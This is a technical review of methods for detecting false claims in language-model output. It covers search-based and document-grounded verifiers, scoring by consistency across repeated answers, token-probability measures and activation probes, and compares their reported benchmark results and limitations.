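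FaStfact's average score is very close to the human one, but partly because its errors cancel out. It scored biographies too high, at 0.677 against a human score of 0.522, and a set of open-ended questions and essays too low, at 0.774 against 0.889. Its labels for individual claims (supported, non-supported or irrelevant) matched the annotators' labels 92.9% of the time. The paper reports how many claims the annotators removed from FaStfact's list, added to it or revised, which suggests that they started from its output. This would give FaStfact an advantage over the other systems.

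The sentence-level test was less favourable to FaStfact. On the sentences that both systems covered, its balanced accuracy was 65.1%, against 74.4% for VeriScore. It also used about three quarters as many tokens as VeriScore (22,800 against 30,800), compared with a quarter in the first test. SAFE used the most tokens in both tests and was barely better than guessing in the second. Its high F1@K′ may mean that it accepts almost every claim, which would give responses high scores but catch few errors. Wang and colleagues were testing a rival system of their own, but that gives them no obvious reason to favour VeriScore over FaStfact.

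Wang and colleagues also tested whether whole pages help, using a version of their own system, ElementCheck. It caught 16% of unsupported sentences with snippets from ten search results, but 9% with passages from five full pages, perhaps because the longer text included more irrelevant material. Keeping the snippets and running a second, narrower search on whatever remained undecided raised the figure to 52%, but lowered the share of supported sentences that the system accepted from 95% to 89%.

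Searching again also works with small models. ClaimCheck, a system by Putta, Devasier and Li (2025), plans its queries, summarises what it finds and searches again if necessary. With a model of only 4 billion parameters, it reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, ahead of earlier systems that used GPT-4o or a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. AVeriTeC consists of separate claims, though, so the result is of little use for estimating how much computation it would take to check all the claims in a long response.

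### Checking against a supplied document

Models can add information that isn't in the source, even when they have it at hand. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a summarisation leaderboard from the company Vectara, on which hallucination rates in October 2026 ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% for the latest models of four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google. Vectara measures these rates with its own detector, so they include that detector's mistakes.

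The older kind of verifier is an entailment classifier, which scores how likely a passage is to make a claim true. AlignScore, for example, was trained on a range of language tasks, including question answering (*InFi-Check*, 2026). Such classifiers are small and fast, but *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) identifies two weaknesses. First, the classifiers often have to split a long document into pieces, so if one piece names Curie's prize and another gives the year, neither supports a claim that states both. Second, the score that best separates true claims from false ones differs between datasets, so a threshold that works for news summaries may fail on meeting notes.

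MiniCheck (2024) showed that training data could matter more than model size. Small models trained on artificial pairs of documents and claims matched GPT-4 at checking claims against documents. A later 7-billion-parameter version was trained on data written by the much larger Llama 3.1 405B and for a time led LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard for document-based verifiers. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* attributes this result to how the training data was selected. Among MiniCheck's successors, FactCG added training claims that require the model to connect several facts in a document, and ClearCheck trained on several related tasks at once.

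LLM-AggreFact now tests verifiers on 29,320 claims from 11 datasets and ranks them by average balanced accuracy. In mid-November 2026, the top five were all "decision models", commercial models that answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max was first with 79.5%, Cloudflare's Clef was second with 79.0%, and Liquid AI's d1-ultra was fifth with 78.5%. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% (95% confidence interval 78.5% to 80.5%) for GauntletScore, which their company sells. These gaps are too small to show which verifier is best.

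Progress on this benchmark has been slow. *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for MiniCheck-7B on the same 11 datasets, which average about 77.5%, only two points below the current leaders. One dataset, ExpertQA, is especially hard, and every leading system scores about 60% on it.

Similar averages can hide very different mistakes. GauntletScore puts each part of a claim to two decision models, A and B. It consults a third, general-purpose model, C, unless the first two are both confident that the claim has support, and it counts a contradiction only if two models agree. Hobbs and Hinson compared the system with each model alone on a sample of 2,992 claims:

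| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Model C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

If a set of responses contained 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, model A would flag 68 unsupported claims and 95 supported ones at these rates. Model C would flag 80 unsupported claims and 183 supported ones. Model C has the higher balanced accuracy, but 70% of its flags would be false alarms, compared with 58% for model A.

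Hobbs and Hinson also found evidence for checking small units. In one dataset, each "claim" is a news summary of several sentences, often with a single wrong detail. Model A caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries when it checked each one as a whole, and GauntletScore caught 33. It corrected 15 of model A's verdicts in this dataset, and eight of those corrections depended on checking the summary one sentence at a time.

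Verifiers do worse on unfamiliar material. *FISCAL* (2025) tested MiniCheck-7B on three sets of financial claims, where its accuracy was 72%, 69% and 59%. Further training on artificial financial data raised this to 87%, 76% and 63%, with the largest gain on the set that came from the same source as the training data. *PremiseCheck* (2026) looked for factual errors in peer reviews of research papers, where 308 of 6,466 comments contained errors. Its AUROC was 0.63 with the decision model Jev as the verifier and 0.54, close to guessing, with MiniCheck-7B.

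### Context and reasoning

If the error about Curie spans two sentences and the second is "She received it in 1911", a verifier that is given only the second sentence cannot determine which prize "it" refers to. ContextCheck gives the verifier the unchanged sentence along with all the earlier ones. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a response introduces two phones, recommends "the former" and continues, "Its body is made of titanium." The verifier identifies which phone "its" refers to, then looks for the material in the product specifications.

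Yin and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B model to do this and tested it on sentences that depend on context. The table gives macro-F1 for three sources of text.

| Verifier | Interviews | Council meetings | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCheck | 91.4% | 92.2% | 83.6% |
| Best other open verifier | 80.1% | 79.7% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7% | 89.9% | 85.1% |

The extra sentences explain only part of the lead. When the researchers removed them from both training and testing, ContextCheck's score on council meetings fell to 88.6%, still nine points ahead of the best competitor. Much of the remaining lead may come from training on similar material, since the researchers made the training and test data the same way. For both the interviews and the council meetings, language models wrote the summaries and labelled the sentences. The researchers then kept only the sentences on which all the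 labelling models agreed, which probably removed many hard cases. On RAGTruth, where people supplied the labels, the lead was four points.

ContextCheck took 317 seconds to check 623 sentences on one high-end graphics processor, about half a second each. A version that wrote out its reasoning took 480 seconds and was less accurate on all three sources.

Reasoning can still be useful if it is short. Ye and colleagues prompt an ordinary language model to follow the strategy of a student answering true-or-false questions about a text. For each claim, it asks:

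1. Does the document mention the subject and object of the claim?
2. Does it support the way the claim describes them?
3. Does it state the relation between them?
4. Can the model infer anything that is still unverified?

Suppose the document says that ice can change into water and water into vapour, "and vice versa", and the claim is that vapour can change into ice. The document never states this directly, so a strict check would reject the claim at the third question. The fourth question lets the model reverse both changes and combine them, so the model accepts the claim. The method answers true or false directly, with no threshold to set, and it used over 80% fewer tokens than letting the model reason freely. It performed about as well as methods that need more computation on two benchmarks and set a new best result on one.

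Researchers have also trained much smaller models to explain their verdicts. Ye and colleagues used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and *ThinknCheck* (2026) used one with 1 billion. To create ThinknCheck's training examples, GPT-4o-mini judged claims from LLM-AggreFact's development set and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers discarded the roughly 21% of examples in which its verdict differed from the human label, so the training data included few of the hardest or most disputed claims.

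### Tagging phrases directly

A phrase tagger marks unsupported phrases in a response without first extracting claims. LettuceDetect (2025), for example, takes the document and the response as input and labels each token of the response as supported or unsupported. Neighbouring unsupported tokens form a phrase that an interface can highlight, so no claim has to be matched back to the response. But it can still be unclear which words to mark when changing either of two would correct the error, as with "Physics" and "1911".

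Taggers can also depend heavily on their training data. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth. When Yin and colleagues scored it on whole sentences, its macro-F1 was 79.5% on RAGTruth, the highest among ContextCheck's open competitors, but 46.1% on council meetings, the lowest of all the verifiers. These scores measure whether it flagged the right sentences, not whether it marked the right words.

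*SIRIN* (2026), a software toolkit, offers several kinds of detector through one interface and can score the whole response or each phrase. It can also check, before the model writes anything, whether the document contains enough information to answer the question. This could prevent some unsupported claims.

### When the evidence is missing or wrong

The most common difficulty may be finding the evidence. *PROBE* (2026) divides detection into splitting the text into claims, finding evidence, evaluating it and locating the error, and tests each step separately, using 12,000 cases in total. Of these steps, current language models had the most trouble with finding evidence. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that information on the open web may also be behind a paywall or on an obscure site.

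Sources can also be wrong, as Wikipedia was about the awards for the film *Kick*, or contradict each other. FactReasoner, the checker inside FactCorrector, is designed to weigh sources against each other. As Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe it, the system starts with a probability of 0.5 that a claim is true. It also gives each retrieved passage a starting probability of being true, such as 0.99 for a reliable source and less for a weaker one, so the result depends on knowing in advance which sources are reliable. A second model estimates which passages support or contradict the claim and each other. FactReasoner combines these estimates with the starting probabilities to get a final probability for the claim, and labels it true if that is above 0.5, false if below, and unverified if exactly 0.5.

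Several websites may repeat one original mistake. GauntletScore counts evidence with a shared origin only once. However, Hobbs and Hinson switched off its web search and source weighing for their benchmark test, so their results do not show how well this way of counting works.

Some evidence is accurate but misleading. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives the example of a statistic that is at an all-time low this year, although the same seasonal dip happens every year. Its instructions let the verifier call such evidence mixed, but the study reports that language models underuse such verdicts and choose a side instead.

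A page can also be correct when it is written and wrong later. An article from before Bulgaria joined the euro would contradict a response that correctly says 21 EU countries use it. Checking claims against what a model learned in training carries the same risk. If FaStfact's model learned the old count of 20 and is confident in it, the system could accept that number without searching. A safer system would compare the date of the evidence with the date the claim refers to.

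A verifier can misjudge a claim even when it has good evidence. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents, rather than people, review a sample of GauntletScore's errors on claims from Wikipedia. The system often rejected a fair paraphrase or refused to confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing. An automatic rule for comparing numbers was also too strict. Across the full benchmark, it rejected 29 unsupported claims and 107 supported ones.

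### When "unsupported" does not mean "false"

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) distinguishes unverified claims from false ones in a model's memo about the retailer Home Depot. The memo gave the average customer purchase as $89.11, which the reviewers marked unverified because the source documents contained no matching figure. The memo also claimed that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, which was false because the filing included it. The reviewers set aside the memo's description of the investment outlook as "constructive" because it was an opinion with no single fact to check.

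Many detectors would give the first two claims the same label. VeriFastScore's model outputs only "supported" and "unsupported", and LLM-AggreFact scores verifiers on the same two categories. FaStfact's verifier distinguishes refuted claims from those with conflicting or insufficient evidence, but the system merges all three when calculating a score. *ThinknCheck* defends using two labels by arguing that direct contradictions are rare in this kind of work. If so, an "unsupported" label usually means that the verifier found no adequate support, rather than evidence against the claim.

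In the two collections of model responses that Rajendhran and colleagues used, VeriScore labelled 32% and 41% of claims unsupported. An interface that presented all of these claims as false would include some that were unsupported only because the search had failed.

A claim's absence from a source is stronger evidence against it when the source would be expected to mention it if it were true. If a response says that Curie won a third Nobel Prize in 1921 and a complete list of her prizes does not include it, the claim is almost certainly false. If the response says that she disliked coffee, the same list is no evidence either way. If a verifier labels both claims "unsupported", readers can't tell from the label which one the source contradicts.

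## Can a model's own answers and probabilities show which claims are false?

When a search finds nothing, a detector can still get evidence from the model that wrote the response. It can ask the model the same question again and check whether a claim recurs, read the probability the model assigned to each word, or ask the model how likely the claim is to be true. These methods need no documents, but they measure the model's confidence, which can be high even when a claim is false.

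### Why invented details vary

A language model writes by drawing each token from a probability distribution. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many texts about Messi gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" almost none. After "John Smith is a", the model has little information, so it spreads the probability over many professions. If the model completes each sentence ten times with some randomness, it will nearly always call Messi a footballer but may give John Smith several different jobs.

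The model names a profession for John Smith even though it has no good basis for one. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a common explanation is that training rewards fluent answers more than declining to answer.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect KRAS G12D.

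However, if a misconception appears often in the training data, the model gives it a high probability and repeats it almost every time.

### Comparing a claim with repeated answers

The simplest consistency score leaves the extra answers whole. The detector splits the original response into claims, has the model answer the original question m more times, and checks each claim s against each new answer y_j:

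c(s) = (1/m) Σ η(y_j, s)

Here η(y_j, s) is the probability that answer y_j entails claim s, as estimated by an entailment classifier. Suppose a model writes five more answers about Curie:

| New answer | Entails "studied in Paris" | Entails "won the physics prize in 1911" |
|---|---|---|
| Dates the physics prize to 1911 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Mentions prizes in 1903 and 1911 but not their fields | 0.95 | 0.20 |
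| Dates physics to 1903 and chemistry to 1911 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Dates physics to 1903 and omits chemistry | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Mentions the physics prize without a year | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| **Average, c(s)** | **0.94** | **0.25** |

A threshold of 0.5 would flag the claim about the prize and pass the one about Paris, even though one of the five answers repeats the error. The score of 0.25 is useful for ranking claims, but it does not mean that the claim has a 25% chance of being true.

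The choice of η determines how an answer is scored when it doesn't address a claim. Suppose a sixth answer leaves out where Curie studied, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.03 to entailment, 0.02 to contradiction and 0.95 to neither. Using the entailment probability alone gives a score of 0.03. Using the probability of no contradiction gives 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. A third option is to ignore the "neither" category, which gives 0.03/(0.03 + 0.02) = 0.60.

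Bouchard and colleagues found that plain entailment ranked claims best in all ten combinations of model and question set they tested. This makes sense if the model's other answers usually omit an invented detail rather than contradict it. But a true, minor detail that the model rarely mentions also gets a low score.

SelfCheckGPT, the 2023 method by Manakul and colleagues, introduced this approach for models that return only text. It scored sentences instead of claims, in 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. For each passage, the researchers generated 20 more and compared them with the original in five ways:

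- **Similarity:** find the most similar sentence in each new passage and average the similarities.
- **Questions:** write multiple-choice questions about the sentence and check whether the new passages lead to the same answers.
- **Word counts:** build a simple statistical model from the passages and calculate how likely it makes the sentence.
- **Entailment:** average the probability that each new passage contradicts the sentence.
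- **Prompting:** ask a language model whether each new passage supports the sentence.

A higher SelfCheckGPT score means that an error is more likely, unlike a higher factuality score. With prompting, for example, a sentence that 15 of the 20 passages fail to support scores 0.75. Manakul and colleagues report that SelfCheckGPT was considerably better at finding false sentences than GPT-3's own token probabilities were.

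### Matching claims and building graphs

Entailment classifiers can struggle with long texts, so some methods also split the new answers. For each claim or sentence in the original response, the detector finds the best match in each new answer and averages the results:

c(s) = (1/m) Σ max η(s′, s)

where the maximum is over all the units s′ in answer y_j. This gives the classifier two short texts to compare but, like splitting a long document, it misses support that is spread over two units. Bouchard and colleagues tested matching only with sentences because matching claims would have needed too many comparisons.

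Graph methods use the connections among all the claims and answers. A language model splits every answer into claims and merges the duplicates. The detector then links each claim to every answer that entails it. Counting a claim's links gives much the same information as the simple entailment score. Closeness centrality, one of the more successful alternatives, also uses indirect links. It divides the smallest possible total distance from a claim to every other claim and answer in the graph by the actual total.

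Suppose five answers contain four different claims between them. All five contain "born in Warsaw" and "studied in Paris", one dates the physics prize to 1911, and the other four date it to 1903. The smallest possible total distance from a claim is 11, with one step to each of the five answers and two to each of the other three claims.

- "Born in Warsaw" has a total distance of 11, so its closeness is 11/11 = 1.
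- The 1903 claim is one step from four answers, three steps from the fifth, two steps from Warsaw and Paris, and four steps from the 1911 claim. The total is 15 and the closeness is 0.73.
- The 1911 claim is one step from one answer and three steps from each of the other four. Its distances to the other claims add another eight, so the total is 21 and the closeness is 0.52.

Here the graph gives the same ranking as counting links. The two methods can differ when several claims each appear in only one answer. Such a claim gets a higher closeness if the rest of its answer agrees with the other answers than if its answer describes a different person.

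### Asking a separate question about each claim

Repeated biographies may cover different facts, so a claim can be missing from them for reasons unrelated to its truth. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about each claim directly:

1. A language model writes questions that the claim could answer, such as "In what year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Physics?"
2. The original model answers each question several times.
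3. The detector groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, as "1903" and "She won it in 1903" do.
4. It calculates the semantic entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C), where p(C) is the probability of group C, and averages the result over the questions.

The standard version calculates p(C) from token probabilities. When those probabilities aren't available, a "discrete" version uses the share of answers in each group instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well.

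For biographies, semantic entropy is calculated from three new answers to each question plus the original claim. If all four agree, the entropy is 0. If two are 1903 and two are 1911, it is 0.69. If all three new answers are 1903 and the original claim is 1911, the entropy is lower, at 0.56, although the evidence against the claim is stronger. The entropy is also 0.56 if two new answers support the claim and one does not. Semantic entropy therefore measures how much the answers disagree, but not whether most of them disagree with the claim.

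The researchers tested the method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. It ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true. On short questions put to models from 2023, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning. Grouping can also introduce errors. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

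Atomic claims are often hard to turn into suitable questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so varied answers do not indicate an error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one correct answer but reveals it. A sentence listing all five professions can be turned into a better question, "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" This helps explain why, in their study, question-based scoring usually worked better on sentences than on claims. Farquhar and colleagues also used larger units, which often contained several atomic claims.

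Bouchard and colleagues' scoring formula may have contributed to the poor results on claims, because it compares the new answers with one another but leaves out the original claim. If a model answered "1903" every time, the false claim about 1911 would get a perfect score.

### When one false premise shapes the whole answer

Repeated biographies of the same person can agree because they start from the same mistake. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B for five biographies of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Three described him as an Irish architect, so that claim had a support score of 0.60. One of these three made 11 false claims about his career, including an invented firm and invented awards. But when the model was asked separately "What is Rory Byrne's profession?", it answered architect once and civil engineer twice.

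IUQ (Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification) combines both kinds of check. The model writes up to three questions about each claim and answers each one three times without seeing the biography. It then estimates how far the answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. For Byrne's profession, the estimates were 0.5, 1 and 1, so the claim's agreement with the separate answers was 1 − 2.5/3, or 0.17. The paper calls this agreement "faithfulness", although no source document is involved. IUQ uses it to adjust the share of biographies that support the claim. Disagreement over an early claim also counts against later ones, but the effect fades over the course of the response.

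The paper's formula for this adjustment seems to contain a mistake. It defines uncertainty as the support score multiplied by the accumulated disagreement, so a claim that no biography supported would have zero uncertainty. The discussion of Byrne instead describes disagreement as a reason to give the support less weight.

Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 biographies and 50 prompts on other subjects:

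| Method | Average AUROC, biographies | Average AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that entail the claim | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

The gain over simple entailment is about 0.03 on biographies and 0.02 on the other subjects. To test whether the gain came from detecting false premises, the researchers compared the answers with the claims after each claim instead of those before it. This version did worse in 11 of 12 settings, which suggests the earlier context matters. It still kept somewhat less than half the gain on biographies, so part of the benefit comes simply from asking more questions.

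IUQ also uses more tokens than the graph method. Fan and colleagues estimate the increase at about 47%, but their baseline includes the tokens used to check claims against Wikipedia for the experiment. A detector in ordinary use would not need that check, and without it their figures imply an increase of about 80%.

### Which consistency score works best?

In the broadest comparison, Bouchard and colleagues gave five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) 500 biography prompts and 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model wrote one response to each prompt and ten more for comparison. For the question-based method, each model answered one question per claim, giving one main answer and five more for comparison.

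The table shows the best AUROC for each type of method, as a range over the five models. The compute requirements are for a response with 25 claims and follow from the paper's formulas and set-up. The output counts include the output that splits the response into claims.

| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Extra model outputs | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 | 250 |
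| Graph of claims and answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 | 750 |
| Question about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 | 125 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 | 26 | none |

Comparing claims with whole answers is the best choice overall. In all ten settings, its AUROC was within 0.01 of the best method's and its AUPRC was the highest. Graph methods needed about three times as many outputs and comparisons for almost no gain. Question-based scoring needed by far the most outputs and was often little better than guessing.

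The simple method also doesn't need ten extra answers. Using three extra answers instead of one raised AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, but using more than five usually added less than 0.01. With five extra answers, checking a 25-claim response takes six extra outputs and 125 comparisons.

Even so, the best method's AUROC was only about 0.67 for some models, so it rated the false claim as more likely to be true in about a third of true–false pairs. The science and geography prompts also covered the topics with the longest Wikipedia articles in their categories, so the results may not apply to obscure subjects, where models are more likely to invent details.

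### Separating doubt about facts from doubt about words

A detector can use the token probabilities from the original response instead of generating extra answers. The simplest method multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a claim. Others average the log probabilities or find the most uncertain token.

A low probability can also reflect uncertainty about something other than the facts. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. A model may be uncertain about what to mention next, such as a person's year of graduation or field of study; about wording, such as whether to write "art" or "painting"; or about the fact itself, such as whether the person studied painting, acting or sculpture. Only uncertainty about the fact suggests that the claim may be false.

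Their method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to isolate this third kind. For each word, it takes up to ten of the model's most likely choices and puts each one in place of the original word. An entailment classifier then compares the new wording with the original. If the new wording entails the original, the two count as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, it counts as a competing fact. If it does neither, the method ignores it as a different kind of statement. The score for the word is

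CCP = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

Suppose a response says that Curie "moved" to Paris and won the physics prize in "1911", and that the model gave each of these words a probability of 0.45:

| Word | Same meaning | Contradiction | Neither | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "moved" | moved 0.45, relocated 0.35 | none | travelled 0.20 | 0.80/0.80 = 1 |
| "1911" | 1911 0.45 | 1903 0.35 | recognition 0.20 | 0.45/0.80 = 0.56 |

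A detector that used only the original probabilities would treat the two words alike. CCP treats the year as uncertain but not "moved", because the main alternative to "moved" means the same thing. In the second row, "recognition" could begin "in recognition of her work", which is unrelated to the date. The score for a claim is the product of its word scores, and function words such as "the" count as 1.

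On English biographies by four older models, CCP had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for multiplying the original probabilities. It added only 3% to 8% to the running time, not counting the time to extract claims and match them to the response. On 100 claims that people had labelled, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for FActScore's check against Wikipedia. That sample is too small to show that token probabilities are better than outside evidence.

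In later tests by Fan and colleagues, CCP did much worse than scoring each claim by the share of repeated answers that entailed it. Across the five open models, CCP's average AUROC was 0.65 on biographies and 0.53 on other subjects, compared with 0.85 and 0.73 for the repeated-answer score.

### What commercial interfaces reveal

Consistency scores and stated confidence need only text. Other methods need token probabilities, and access to these has changed over time. ChatGPT did not provide them when Manakul and colleagues developed SelfCheckGPT. GPT-4 did not provide them when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but did by the time their paper appeared in 2024. Fadeeva and colleagues could get only five alternatives per token from OpenAI, compared with the ten they used for open models. Using five instead of ten on an open model lowered CCP's AUROC by 0.02.

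When a model's probabilities are unavailable, another model can estimate them from the finished text. Manakul and colleagues tried this with the open model LLaMA on GPT-3's passages, but LLaMA's estimates worked noticeably worse than GPT-3's own probabilities.

Even when a service provides token probabilities, they may be a poor guide to truth. Bouchard and colleagues calculated the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each biography and compared it with the share of claims that were true. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for each of the two Gemini models. A detector based on token probabilities therefore needs to be tested on each model it will be used with.

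### Asking the model how sure it is

A detector can also ask the model whether a claim is true. One version of this method, called P(True), uses the probability that the model's first word is "True". It requires an extra query and access to token probabilities. Fadeeva and colleagues tested it with older models on English biographies and found an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.61. Farquhar and colleagues found that a version with worked examples in the prompt seemed to improve with model size.

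*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses the probabilities to measure how certain the model is of its verdict. It separately adds up the probabilities of the tokens that mean "true" and those that mean "false". If the two most likely tokens give the same verdict, the certainty is 1. Otherwise, the certainty is the difference between the two totals. For example, if "True" has a probability of 0.55 and "False" has 0.40, the certainty is 0.15.

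The paper argues that the wording of the prompt affects this measure less than it affects confidence stated in words. But using only the top two tokens can exaggerate certainty. If "True" has a probability of 0.35, "true" has 0.33 and "False" has 0.32, the certainty is 1 because the calculation leaves out "False".

Asking a model to state its confidence in a claim requires no token probabilities. Bouchard and colleagues asked each model to choose one of six phrases for each claim, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". These ratings ranked claims less well than scoring based on repeated answers, but usually better than question-based scoring. The method is simple, but six options leave many claims tied, and the percentages are only self-reported.

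### Errors that the model repeats every time

All these methods have trouble detecting errors when the model shows little doubt. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*, using short trivia and science questions. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. They then tested how well different methods separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets.

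| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy was the best of these methods on inconsistent errors in nearly every setting, but on self-consistent errors it was often worse than guessing. This follows largely from the definition, because the entropy is close to zero when all the answers agree on an error. Correct answers sometimes vary, so the detector ranks the error as more reliable than some correct answers. Token probabilities and P(True) do not depend on repeated answers, but they also did worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones.

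Larger models do not seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, across sizes from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much less common as size increased, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If newer models follow this pattern, comparing repeated answers will miss a growing share of their errors. However, the study used short answers and did not measure how often self-consistent errors occur among the claims in long responses.

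A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the answer and trained a probe, a small classifier, on that model's internal activations. Combining this probe with one on the original model improved the detection of self-consistent errors in every setting they tested.

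## Can false claims be read from a model's internal activity?

A model can write a false claim even if its own activations would have helped to identify the error. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) attribute this to the model writing one token at a time and being unable to take a token back. When they gave GPT-4 the opening "Pluto is the smallest", it continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is one of the largest dwarf planets. "Smallest" was a plausible word, since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but it left few true ways to finish the sentence. A detector can use the activations from the end of the sentence, which reflect all of it.

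### From activations to a score

The 7-billion-parameter models that Azaria and Mitchell used have 32 layers, and each layer produces 4,096 activations, called its hidden state, for every token. A linear probe looks for a weighted sum of these numbers that separates true statements from false ones:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations for a token at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If p is the probability of an error, the factuality score is 1 − p.

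Suppose a layer had only three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had w = (0.8, 0.5, −0.4) and b = −0.2. The weighted sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.7, so p would be 0.67. Training compares p with a label y, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, using the loss −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]. The loss is 0.40 if the token is part of an error and 1.10 if it is not. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss over thousands of examples, but does not change the language model.

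Azaria and Mitchell use a small neural network instead of a single weighted sum in their method, SAPLMA. They trained the network on 6,084 short statements about six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and the same sentence with 34 in place of 1. To check that it was not just learning facts about one topic, they always tested it on a topic left out of training. Half the statements were true, and the network's average accuracy was 71% with the model OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B. Asking OPT-6.7b directly whether a statement was true, with a few examples in the prompt, gave about 54%.

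SAPLMA did worse on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. Its accuracy was at most 64%, partly because it rated about 70% of the sentences as true. Using some of the sentences to choose a stricter threshold raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. The layer that gave the best accuracy also changed, from the 20th to the 28th. Later work has often found the strongest signal closer to the middle of the model. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) locates it in layers 13 to 18 of 32 for a Llama and a Mistral model, but in layers 19 to 25 of 28 for a Qwen model.

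### Scoring names and dates during generation

SAPLMA gives one score to a finished statement. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* trains probes that score every token as the model writes it, so an interface could highlight a doubtful name or date immediately. These probes don't need claim extraction because their training data has entities, such as people, places, dates and citations, labeled in the original text.

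Claude 4 Sonnet supplied the labels. It picked out the entities in each response, searched the web, and labelled each one as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The last two labels counted as errors. In a check of 50 entities, a person agreed with 84% of the labels. In another test, Claude found 81% of 904 errors inserted into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

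A wrong entity may contain only one wrong token, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". The training loss therefore has two parts. The first compares every token's score with its label, and the second uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity. The second part requires just one high score in a false entity, but low scores for all tokens in a true one. Training starts with the first part and gradually shifts to the second. An entity's final score is the highest score among its tokens.

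The researchers also trained a stronger version with LoRA, which adds small trainable components to the model's layers. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The probability baseline is the better of two simple measures based on token probabilities.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Token probabilities | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual responses | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
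| Long medical responses | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

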